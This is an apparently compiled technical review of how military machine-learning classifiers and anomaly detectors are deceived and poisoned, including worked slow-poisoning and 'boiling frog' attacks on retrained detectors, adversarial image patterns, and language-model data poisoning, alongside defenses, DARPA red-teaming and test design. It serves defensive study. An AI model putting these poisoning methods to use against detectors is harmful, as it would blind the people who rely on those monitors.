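The study did not test deliberate deception. Some players may well have bluffed, but nobody marked when. The researchers used each game's final group as the correct answer for every moment of that game. If a player pretended to prepare an air attack and then attacked on the ground, a prediction of "Air" during the bluff would count as an error. The accuracy figures therefore don't separate errors caused by successful deception from errors caused by ambiguous movements.

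The pursuit game that Sharma and colleagues studied did not include deliberate deception either. Training rewarded the evader for avoiding its pursuers and gave it no reason to mislead observers. The evader used the same learned policy in every chase, yet it circled in two distinct ways against pursuers that followed fixed rules.

Behavioral groups therefore don't always match purposes. In the pursuit game, one purpose produced several groups. With a feint, two purposes produce the same movements, so a clustering algorithm puts them in one group. A column feinting toward B and one attacking B could take identical steps up to (−2, 3), so only later movements or information from elsewhere could separate them.

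In *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022) at the US Army Research Laboratory propose a more suitable setting, a wargame for teams of people and programs called ARL Battlespace. They outline a simple deception scenario in which a program has to reason about what its opponent believes. They argue that recent advances in AI reasoning came mostly from games with complete information and little deception. If players in such a game recorded each bluff as they made it, researchers could count missed feints and false alerts over hundreds of attempts, which was not possible in the smaller RAID experiments.

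## Retraining on new data without being misled by the enemy

A classifier gets worse if the defender never retrains it, because the enemy fields new equipment, repaints its trucks and changes its routines. But if the defender retrains it on everything its sensors record, the enemy can choose what the classifier learns by controlling what it shows those sensors.

### Retraining and repainting

The painted Russian trucks show why a defender cannot simply stop retraining. Humphreys expects Ukraine to retrain and Russia to repaint repeatedly, and according to Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), each round of retraining would need thousands of images of painted vehicles. If drones collected 100 usable images a day, gathering 3,000 would delay retraining by a month. However, Russia has to repaint every truck, while Ukraine can retrain one model and copy it to every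 drone.

Artificial images could shorten the wait. Stein and colleagues improved their detector by adding foliage and netting to existing photographs. Designers could add stripes the same way as soon as the first painted truck appears.

Ordinary footage is plentiful. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war to train AI for drones. One person watching 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to watch it all, so software has to select most of the training examples, and people can check only a few.

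### False alarms on civilian objects

Retraining on one pattern can cause errors even if the enemy plants nothing in the data. Marijan warns, for example, about false alarms on civilian vehicles and buildings. If only military trucks have stripes in the training pictures, a classifier can label those trucks correctly by checking only for stripes. It will then mistake a delivery van with bold lettering for a military truck.

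Suppose drones film 30 painted military trucks a day and 50 civilian vehicles with bold stripes or logos. If the retrained classifier flags 27 of the trucks and 20 of the civilian vehicles, 43 percent of those alarms are false. If Russia then stops using the paint, every alarm that bold markings still trigger will be false. Designers can reduce these false alarms by adding striped buses, ambulances and buildings to the training pictures, labeled as civilian. They should also measure the false alarms again whenever the enemy changes its paint.

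### How planted data move a threshold

Slow poisoning is an attack on a detector that retrains on its own recent data. The enemy plants data that look almost normal, waits for the detector to learn from them, and then plants slightly stranger data.

Suppose a program measures how long each enemy unit transmits by radio every day. The average is 20 minutes, and an alarm sounds for any reading more than 10 minutes above the average, so the threshold starts at 30. Each week the program recalculates the average from the past week's readings, leaving out any that set off the alarm. The enemy wants a unit preparing an attack to transmit for 34 minutes unnoticed, so it raises the average by having other units transmit for exactly as long as the threshold allows.

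| Threshold in minutes | 10% of readings planted | 30% planted | All planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30 |
| After 1 week | 31.0 | 33.0 | 40 |
| After 2 weeks | 31.1 | 33.9 | 50 |
| After 3 weeks | 31.1 | 34.2 | 60 |

When 10 percent of the readings are planted, the threshold never rises much above 31 minutes, because the genuine readings keep pulling the average back. When 30 percent are planted, the 34-minute transmission passes after three weeks. If the enemy controls every reading, the threshold rises by 10 minutes a week without limit.

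Many detectors also recalculate the margin above the average, which helps the attacker. Suppose the margin is three standard deviations, the genuine readings have a standard deviation of 3.3 minutes, and the threshold again starts at 30 minutes. If 30 percent of the readings are planted, they raise both the average and the spread, and after one week the threshold reaches about 39 minutes, instead of 33 with a fixed margin.

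### How much of the data the enemy must control

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyzed a detector of this type with many features. It stores the average of its training data, called the centroid, and flags any input more than a fixed distance from it. They assumed the attacker always knows the detector's exact state. The attacker then does best by placing each planted point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the input the attacker wants to hide.

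If a share *ν* of the data is planted and the genuine data keep passing the alarm, the centroid moves on average by no more than *ν*/(1 − *ν*) radii, however long the attack lasts. To hide an input that lies *D* radii outside the accepted region, the attacker therefore needs a share of at least

*ν* = *D*/(1 + *D*).

In the radio example, 34 minutes is 4 minutes over the threshold and the radius is 10, so *D* is 0.4 and the enemy needs 29 percent of the readings.

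Kloft and Laskov applied the formula to 20 kinds of attack on web servers, using real web traffic as the normal data. According to the formula, the attacker needed to control between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the traffic, depending on the attack. They then simulated one attack for which the formula gave 15.2 percent. The attack failed when the attacker controlled 14 percent of the traffic and succeeded at 16 percent, so the formula was accurate in this case.

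These shares are small because the web attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. By the same formula, an input a full radius outside would require half the data. An enemy would therefore find it easier to make a slightly modified truck seem normal than to do the same for an entirely new launcher.

The limit gives less protection in war, because the enemy supplies nearly all the readings about its own units. The share of those readings that it plants depends mainly on how much effort it is willing to make.

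A detector that never discards old data is harder for an attacker to shift. Suppose the attacker controls all the new data and wants to move the detector's centroid by three radii. This takes 3,000 planted points if the detector keeps a fixed window of 1,000 points, but about 19,000 if it starts with 1,000 and keeps everything. However, this detector is equally slow to adapt to genuine changes. Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the stored point most similar to each new one, which keeps the stored data varied, but the attacker still made steady progress.

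### The boiling frog attack

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a detector that looks for unusual traffic on a large computer network. Every five minutes, it records the traffic on 54 links as a list *x*. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the measurements vary most. Four directions describe most of the normal traffic, so the detector rebuilds *x* from those four and measures what is left over:

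*R*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *VV*ᵀ*x*‖².

Here *x* is measured relative to the average, and the columns of *V* are the four directions. The alarm sounds when *R* is large.

An attacker who plans to flood one route through the network first sends irregular bursts of extra traffic along it. The bursts increase the variation on that route, so the directions PCA learns shift toward it. The later flood then leaves a smaller remainder outside those directions. A flood exactly along one of them would leave no remainder, however large it was.

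Before the attacker planted any traffic, the detector missed about 4 percent of floods. After the attacker added an average of 10 percent to the traffic on the route for one week, the detector missed 24 percent. In the "boiling frog" version, the attacker gradually increases the planted traffic over several weeks. When traffic on the route grew by 5 percent a week, the attacker had a 50 percent chance of evading detection after three weeks.

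Before retraining, the detector removed any measurements it had flagged. This did little to stop the attack, because the detector rejected only about 5 percent of the slowly growing planted traffic. When the planted traffic grew by 15 percent a week, the detector rejected more at first, but within about a month it had learned to accept nearly all of it.

The researchers simulated the traffic for these multi-week tests and kept its normal pattern constant. In six months of real traffic, the pattern changed so much that the detector often worked poorly from one week to the next even without an attack. The exact miss rates may therefore not apply to a real network, but natural change would probably make slow planting harder to notice.

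*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes a defense that relies on medians, because extreme values shift a median less than they shift an average. In the radio example, planting 30 percent of the readings eventually raises the average from 20 to 24.3 minutes, but raises the median only to about 21.9. Making the planted transmissions longer does not raise the median further.

Antidote missed about half as many floods as the original detector after one week of planted traffic. When planted traffic raised the route's volume by 2 percent a week, Antidote missed fewer than 20 percent after ten weeks, while the original missed more than 50 percent. Under faster growth, Antidote's miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell as it rejected more of the planted traffic. But the researchers designed their strongest attack to defeat PCA and did not adapt it to Antidote, so an attacker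 who knew about Antidote might do better.

### Detectors that resisted some attacks

Some retrained detectors are hard to poison. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested a neural network that monitors an industrial plant by compressing and rebuilding its sensor readings. The simulated attacker knew everything about the network, including when it would be retrained, and could falsify sensor readings gradually. Only readings that set off no alarm entered the training data.

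On artificial data, two poisoning methods hid only a few types and sizes of attack. On data from a water treatment test plant, they hid none of the ten relevant attacks. One likely reason is that a plant's tank levels, pumps and flows depend on each other, so a false reading has to agree with several others, as in Jones's law of multiple sensors. But the result covers only two methods and one plant, and a better poisoning method might have succeeded.

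*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a classifier that labels programs as harmless or malicious. A novelty alarm picks out the most unusual programs for people to inspect and for the next round of training. This keeps the classifier up to date but makes it easier for an attacker to plant examples, since a planted program only has to look strange to be selected.

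The simulated attacker knew a tenth of the original training data. The attacker added a hidden pattern to harmless programs, which inspectors labeled correctly, and later added the same pattern to malicious ones. The attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled a malicious program as harmless and the alarm did not include it among the 500 most unusual programs.

Planting more examples sometimes made the attack less successful. One alarm, CADE, compressed each program into eight numbers and had to rebuild the program from them. It could not fit many different planted programs close to the ordinary harmless ones, so it moved programs with the pattern farther away, where they looked unusual.

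A defender should not count on this effect, because an attacker could rehearse on a similar system and stop at the most effective number. Using a different alarm may not help either. When Yang and colleagues altered malicious programs without poisoning the training data, CADE flagged the very heavily altered ones as unusual. Another alarm, Transcendent, could still treat such programs as normal, because it measures how far they lie on the harmless side of a boundary rather than how close they are to the typical harmless program.

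### Reference data and limits on sources

A defender can keep a set of reference data that the enemy could not have influenced, such as pictures of captured vehicles that soldiers have inspected. Each new version of the classifier then has to do at least as well on this set as the previous version. Inspection takes time, and the set becomes outdated as equipment changes.

This check detects attacks that cause general damage better than attacks on a narrow target. Reject On Negative Impact, a defense for spam filters, trains a filter with and without each new message, then rejects the messages that make it worse on trusted examples. It rejected every message in an attack meant to ruin the whole filter, but no more than about a quarter of the messages in an attack on one particular future email. Zhou and colleagues' poisoned clustering model would also have passed this check, because it grouped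 ordinary images slightly better than a clean model.

Examining the new data may not reveal a narrow attack either. Granziol (2026) proved in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* that, in a mathematical model of wide neural networks, some mislabeled planted examples remain effective while becoming undetectable to spectral defenses, which look for unusual directions of variation. Records of where each example came from can help, but while they can confirm that a picture came from the defender's own drone, they can't confirm that the vehicle in it was real.

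Defenders can also limit the share of training data that comes from any one source. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an experiment on language models in which 2,000 planted examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The share of planted examples mattered in that attack, though earlier research on language models had found that the absolute number mattered. For a vehicle classifier, a defender could limit how many pictures come from one road or one week. This would make it harder for the enemy to plant pictures, but it would also discard genuine ones when the enemy concentrates its new equipment in one place.

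### Delays, caps and rollback

Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, perhaps for 24 hours, while the defender estimates how many false alarms the updated detector would give. If there are too many, the defender returns to a safe earlier version and switches off updates for a while. Their detector normally flagged 0.1 percent of ordinary web requests, and they found 0.5 percent to be a workable limit.

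The method works because moving the accepted region toward an attack leaves some ordinary inputs outside it. It would not work in the radio example, where the alarm sounds only for transmissions longer than a set limit. Raising that limit produces fewer false alarms, so the detector would seem to be improving.

A cap on each update slows the attack. If the average could rise by at most 0.2 minutes a week, the enemy would need 20 weeks to raise it by 4 minutes. The detector would be equally slow to adjust to a genuine change of routine, and analysts would have to handle the false alarms in the meantime.

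A defender can also keep old versions of the detector and run one alongside the current version. In the radio example, the original version would flag a 34-minute transmission that the retrained one accepts. Analysts could then check whether the difference came from a real change in enemy behavior or from planted readings. If they found planted readings, they could go back to the old version, but they would lose everything the detector had since learned from genuine ones.

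### A trusted core and a zone of doubt

*Adversarial Clustering* (Wei, Xi and Kantarcioglu, 2018) presents a grid-based clustering algorithm for data in which attackers disguise their objects as normal ones. The algorithm divides the data into cells to estimate how crowded each area is. It also needs a handful of labeled examples, which it uses to score how normal each unlabeled object looks. It then joins neighboring objects into normal and abnormal regions, but leaves mixed regions and isolated objects unlabeled so that analysts can examine them.

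Finally, the algorithm draws a "defensive wall" inside each normal region. One version is an ellipse that encloses every object within a set Mahalanobis distance of the region's average. If the features are normally distributed, the designer can set that distance to enclose a chosen share *α* of the region's normal objects. With *α* at 60 percent and 10,000 ordinary tracks, 4,000 would fall outside and need further checks. Wei and colleagues compare this with airport security, where a few passengers use a fast lane and everyone else goes through a slower check. They choose the size of the wall by modeling a game between the defender and an attacker.

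Retraining automatically on whatever falls inside the wall can fail if the wall moves with the data. Suppose the radio program learned only from readings in the middle 60 percent of the normal range, and the enemy planted 30 percent of all readings at the upper edge of that range. In the first week, the average would rise by only 1.2 minutes, compared with 3 minutes without a wall. After five weeks, however, it would have risen by about 5.6 minutes, which is more than the 4.3-minute limit without a wall. It would still be rising, because the genuine readings that should pull it back would increasingly fall outside the wall. A defender should therefore use trusted examples to fix the wall in place and let people decide when to move it.

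### Which controls researchers have tested

*Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Mohus and Li, 2023) reviewed 86 papers and found a lack of defenses for unsupervised systems, apart from differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect a model. The tests in the table used data from computer networks, software or industrial plants, not military vehicles.

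| Control | Main cost | Evidence against an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leave flagged data out of retraining | The system cannot learn about new equipment without human help | Failed for the PCA detector; held in Kravchik and Shabtai's plant data |
| Limit the share from each source, with a false-alarm limit | Lost examples and delayed updates | Kloft and Laskov's simulated attack failed at 14% of traffic and succeeded at 16% |
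| Use medians instead of averages | Slightly worse results on clean data | Not tested; the attacks targeted the original PCA detector |
| Check new versions on trusted data | Inspection time; the data become outdated | The spam defense stopped a broad attack but mostly missed a narrow one |
| Cap each update and keep old versions | Slow learning; rollback loses genuine lessons | Not tested by Kloft and Laskov or by Rubinstein and colleagues |
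| Trust only a conservative core | Many ordinary objects need checking | Wei and colleagues modeled the attacker mathematically to set the size of the core |

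## Testing a classifier against deception before relying on it

An ordinary accuracy test measures how well a classifier labels data like its training data. Before an army relies on the classifier in war, an evaluator also needs to know how it performs against an enemy trying to mislead it. Computer tests are cheap, so they should come before trials with real vehicles, human opponents and the operators who will use the system. If the classifier fails the computer tests, it can go back to its designers before anyone pays for a field trial.

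### Stating what the enemy can know and afford

The evaluator should first write down what the enemy may know about the classifier, what the enemy can alter, and what it can pay for. Otherwise, a report that the classifier "resisted attack" may mean only that the attacker was weak.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, measured how much an attacker's knowledge of a network matters in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. A small network they trained on CIFAR-10 labeled 73 percent of unaltered photographs correctly. An attacker with an exact copy of the network could reduce its accuracy to 8 percent by altering the photographs. An attacker who knew neither the network's design nor its training data, and had to develop the attack on a substitute, could still reduce its accuracy to 18 percent.

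Secrecy therefore reduced the attack's effect by only 10 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the substitute may have worked so well because CIFAR-10's photographs are very uniform. An enemy would probably find it harder to imitate a classifier trained on secret military images, but an evaluator should not pass a classifier just because its design is secret.

The test plan should include crude attacks as well as sophisticated ones. Zhang and colleagues tested software that identified speakers in Mandarin recordings with 82 percent accuracy. An attack computed with full knowledge of a speech recognition model reduced accuracy to 70 percent, but adding static reduced it to 56 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the computed attack was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker identification.

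Nathaniel Bastian of DARPA argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers have concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. The written test plan is good enough if a separate team could use it to build the attacks and estimate their cost, and if it sets a pass mark for each level of enemy knowledge.

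### Keeping four test sets apart

The evaluator needs separate test sets for familiar inputs, new inputs, manipulated inputs, and inputs that are both new and manipulated. The classifier should label familiar vehicles correctly without raising an alarm. The alarm should flag new vehicles, whether or not the enemy has disguised them. For a familiar vehicle under new paint, either the right label or an alarm is acceptable.

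Combining the sets into one score can hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose a system responds correctly to 98 percent of 900 familiar images, 80 percent of 50 new ones, 30 percent of 40 manipulated ones and none of 10 that are both new and manipulated. Its overall score is 93 percent, even though it failed on every disguised new vehicle. The evaluator should therefore set a minimum score for each set, and test with vehicles, places and seasons that the designers did not use.

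A clustering algorithm needs a different test. The evaluator has to add planted items to a whole batch and check whether the real items change groups, because testing items one at a time would miss this effect.

### Fixing the false-alarm rate before measuring detection

The evaluator should set the alarm's threshold using familiar data and not adjust it afterward. Suppose the scores of familiar and new vehicles both follow normal curves of the same width, with averages 2.56 standard deviations apart. An alarm set to flag 10 percent of familiar vehicles would detect 90 percent of new ones, but one set to flag only 1 percent would detect 59 percent.

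A detection rate from one setting and a false-alarm rate from another do not describe how the alarm performs at either setting. To pass, the alarm has to detect enough new and manipulated inputs at a single setting while staying within the agreed false-alarm rate on fresh data, including data from another season.

### How many trials are enough

A short test without errors leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a classifier makes an error with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no errors in 30 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This equals 5 percent when

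*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

If a classifier makes no errors in 30 trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With one error in 30 trials, the limit rises to about 15 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, the evaluator would need 299 trials without an error.

The trials also have to be independent. Thirty frames from one second of video show the same truck from nearly the same angle, so they are closer to one trial than to 30.

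Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a pattern hid a vehicle in 99 percent of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still reveal it once every 3.3 seconds. They assume that errors in different frames are unrelated, but a pattern that works from one angle may hide the vehicle for as long as the camera keeps that angle. They also leave out false detections, which could make the real ones hard to pick out if they occurred as often.

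### Letting the attacker adapt

Novelty alarms that resisted standard attacks in the laboratory often failed against attackers who knew about them. The evaluator should therefore give the attacking team the alarm's design and enough time to develop an attack against it. The team also has to show that its attack works. If larger changes to an image cause no more errors than small ones, the attack is probably faulty, and the classifier's good result is weak evidence that it can resist deception.

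*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, TNO, 2024) describes a test that allows this check. The test used video of seven military and two civilian vehicles, each driving in a circle 1,000 to 4,500 meters from the cameras. The simulated attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and added one faint pattern to every frame.

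Without a pattern, the detector's mean average precision on daytime thermal video was 59 out of 100. It fell to 39 when the pattern could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness steps out of 255, to 3 when the limit was 8 steps, and to 0 when it was 11. Random noise with a limit of 8 steps had almost no effect, so the pattern's design caused the drop.

At the weakest setting, precision fell by a third, but the detector still found 72 percent of the vehicles, compared with 70 percent without the pattern. This difference between the measures is another reason to count misses at the threshold the system will use.

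Van Lier and colleagues then tested the pattern in conditions the attacker had not trained on. A pattern developed only on vehicles at 1,500 meters reduced precision from 55 to 7 at the other distances. One developed on a BMP-2 and an SUV reduced it from 62 to 2 for the other seven vehicles. Their summary reports a median loss above 95 percent in both tests, but their detailed results show about 90 percent for distance. At 4,500 meters the detector scored only 10 even without an attack, so the 100 percent loss there is weak evidence of the pattern's effect.

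The pattern also worked as the vehicles changed orientation and position, but this was an easier test because the training video already showed the vehicles from most angles.

The attack became much weaker when van Lier and colleagues moved a pattern to another kind of video. The table gives the average percentage loss of precision.

| Pattern developed on | Thermal, day | Thermal, night | Visible light, day |
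|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, day | 97 | 39 | 29 |
| Thermal, night | 42 | 87 | 18 |
| Visible light, day | 7 | 2 | 75 |

Each kind of video had its own separately trained detector, so the different detectors may explain part of the difference. Even so, an evaluator who tested only a pattern made for another sensor could have approved a detector that a purpose-built pattern almost completely disabled.

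The pattern covered the whole frame, so a real attacker would need access to the camera or its video feed. The test shows what an attacker could do with that access, but not what one could do by painting a vehicle.

### Moving from image files to real vehicles

Zhang and colleagues tried to make a digital attack work on a real vehicle. They designed printable patterns against three detectors they knew completely. When they added the patterns to image files, detection fell almost to zero. They then attached printed patterns to a Jeep, drove it through desert and dense foliage, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet.

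At 100 feet, the patterns could make a detector report two objects where there was one Jeep. Above about that height, the camera could not capture the patterns clearly, and they stopped working. Zhang and colleagues give no detection rates for the flights. None of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, and one often labeled the Jeep a building even without a pattern. The trial is good evidence that patterns that work in digital tests may not work on real vehicles, but it cannot show how often they will.

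The radar results come only from simulation. Adding the bright echo of a small reflector to the center of each vehicle reduced a detector's precision from 57 to 32, while reflectors at random positions had no effect. After retraining on similar images, the detector scored 56. A defender can retrain this way only after noticing the reflectors, which should be fairly easy because they show up as bright spots.

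Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because the attacker needs detailed knowledge and cheaper methods often work better. They estimated that hiding something from distant surveillance aircraft could take a pattern the size of a football field.

This conclusion is reasonable for the case the study considered, an aircraft watching from 25,000 feet and as far as 250 kilometers away. It is much less reassuring for a small attack drone, which may come within 100 feet of a truck while its software is still tracking the truck. The study also left out decoys and attacks through computer networks.

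More recent physical evidence includes Stein and colleagues' 2026 photographs of real camouflaged vehicles, but none of them carried a pattern computed to defeat the detector. According to *SABER*, DARPA's description of its current testing program, adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings".

A failed physical attack is evidence of the classifier's robustness only if the same attack works on digital images and the classifier reliably recognizes the unaltered vehicle. The trial also has to cover the distances, angles and weather in which the army will use the system. Otherwise, the attack may have failed only because the pattern was badly printed or the camera was too far away.

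### DARPA's testing programs

DARPA's earlier program, Guaranteed AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), looked for defenses and planned to test them in regular challenges. An article in Communications of the ACM describes one approach, which checks several sensors against each other and against what people know about the real world. Bruce Draper, then the program's manager, thought there might be "no silver bullet" and hoped at least to make AI systems very difficult to deceive. The article gives no results from the challenges.

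DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) announced a 24-month program to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, for battlefield AI. The team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle in one exercise and to make drones fail reconnaissance or strike missions in the other. Each exercise consists of four experiments, each about a week long.

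The announcement did not promise the attacking team passwords or copies of the model in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare different levels of access, from full knowledge to almost none. The team will have to consider several sensors at once, and its score will reflect decisions by a person supervising the system. DARPA also plans to test the effect of poisoned data. Making the tested systems more robust is outside the program's scope, but the team will share its findings with the systems' developers.

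DARPA scores the red team as

1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*),

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled from 0 to 1, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40 percent between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

The team could reach that target without doing any more damage. Suppose the three weights are equal, the vehicle keeps 90 percent of its speed under attack, and time and cost are both 0.6. The score is about 1.43. If the team halves only the time and the cost, the score rises by 40 percent to 2. An army deciding whether to rely on the vehicle should therefore look at *P* separately.

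No SABER results are public yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and in May Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. Kitware's two-year term suggests the work will continue into 2028.

### Letting human opponents deceive freely

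A scripted test contains only the deceptions its designers thought of, so human opponents should be free to combine decoys, false signals, planted data and real feints, and to change their plan after each run. The RAID wargames are a useful model because the opponents could use any tactics and did not know whether they faced software or a human staff.

Chinese forces already practice against deception. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, in which one side fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as enemy artillery. Some of the targets were decoy guns and fake signatures of units and troops. Firing revealed the attackers' positions, and they lost more than half of their firing units. In August 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to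 its drills to make pilots tell them apart.

The winning commander supplied the explanation of what happened at Zhurihe, and the article gives no count of the targets the software misidentified. The exercise still illustrates why an evaluator should measure the result of the battle as well as the classifier's errors. A test of labels alone counts a decoy mistaken for a gun as one error, but at Zhurihe such mistakes exposed real guns to attack.

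The defending force passes if it can still do its job well enough when its opponents try their best. Establishing this takes many missions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the mission success rate from 90 to 70 percent, an evaluator would need about 62 missions with deception and 62 without. An evaluator who saw only a few successful demonstrations could easily miss a drop of that size.

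### Choosing what happens when the classifier is unsure

When a classifier cannot identify an object, the system can hold fire, request data from another sensor or pass the decision to a person. The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake or a delay would cause.

Suppose no civilians are nearby, destroying a launcher gains the defender 10 points, and firing at a decoy loses 4. A second sensor would show whether the launcher is real, but 20 percent of real launchers would leave before it arrived. If the probability that the launcher is real is *p*, firing now is worth 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average, and waiting for the sensor is worth 8*p*. Waiting is better whenever *p* is below two-thirds. If the object might be a school bus and a mistaken strike would lose 1,000 points, firing would be better than holding fire only if *p* were above 99 percent.

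A badly chosen fallback can itself be dangerous. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Zhang and colleagues' account of the official investigation, the software put objects it could not identify into a category called "other" and treated them as stationary. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed, which happened at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software therefore had too little information to predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path. The investigators reported that a later version, which kept the earlier positions, would have prevented the collision.

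Zhang and colleagues conclude that a simple majority vote among sensors may not be enough, because two of the car's three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly. They recommend that software keep following an object even when the sensors disagree about what the object is. Doing so would also help against an enemy who keeps changing a vehicle's appearance.

An enemy can exploit whatever the system does when it is unsure. If it holds fire, the enemy will try to make real launchers look strange. If it asks for another sensor or a person, the enemy can send enough odd objects to keep both busy. The evaluator should therefore test this fallback under a flood of false alarms and check that decisions still arrive in time. Counting every "unsure" as a success would weaken the test, because a classifier that passed every decision to a person would appear to make no errors.

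### Measuring what operators do

People may not catch the errors software passes to them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Alhajjar (2022) argues that people working with AI can recognize an attack and correct the system, but cites no trial. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, worry more about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, especially under stress. Defense One reports that the Chinese military newspaper *PLA Daily* has given a similar warning and recommended wargames in which officers practice overruling bad advice.

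These are mostly expert judgments, not measured error rates. The Uber crash is a real case that happened despite the presence of a human operator, but one crash cannot show how often operators rely too much on software.

A person who relies too much on a program can do worse with it than alone. Suppose an operator working alone spots 80 percent of decoys, and a program flags 70 percent of them. If the operator accepts every correct flag and still spots 80 percent of the decoys the program misses, they catch 94 percent between them. If the operator trusts the program and spots only 20 percent of those it misses, they catch 76 percent.

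An evaluator can test how the software affects operators' decisions by showing the same pictures to operators with and without it, after inserting wrong labels and missed alarms into its output at known points. The evaluator should count how often operators accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. The software passes if operators make better decisions with it than without it and still notice most of its serious errors.

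The test should resemble a real shift. If half the pictures contain decoys, operators will examine them much more closely than they would after six uneventful hours. Telling operators that the software will make mistakes that day would have a similar effect.

Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders specify when and where people may use such systems, that operators qualify before using them, and that units renew their certification regularly. Certification should also require a new test whenever the defender retrains the classifier or the enemy changes how its forces look. For example, a drone that passed in April 2026 would have needed another test in June, after the painted trucks appeared.
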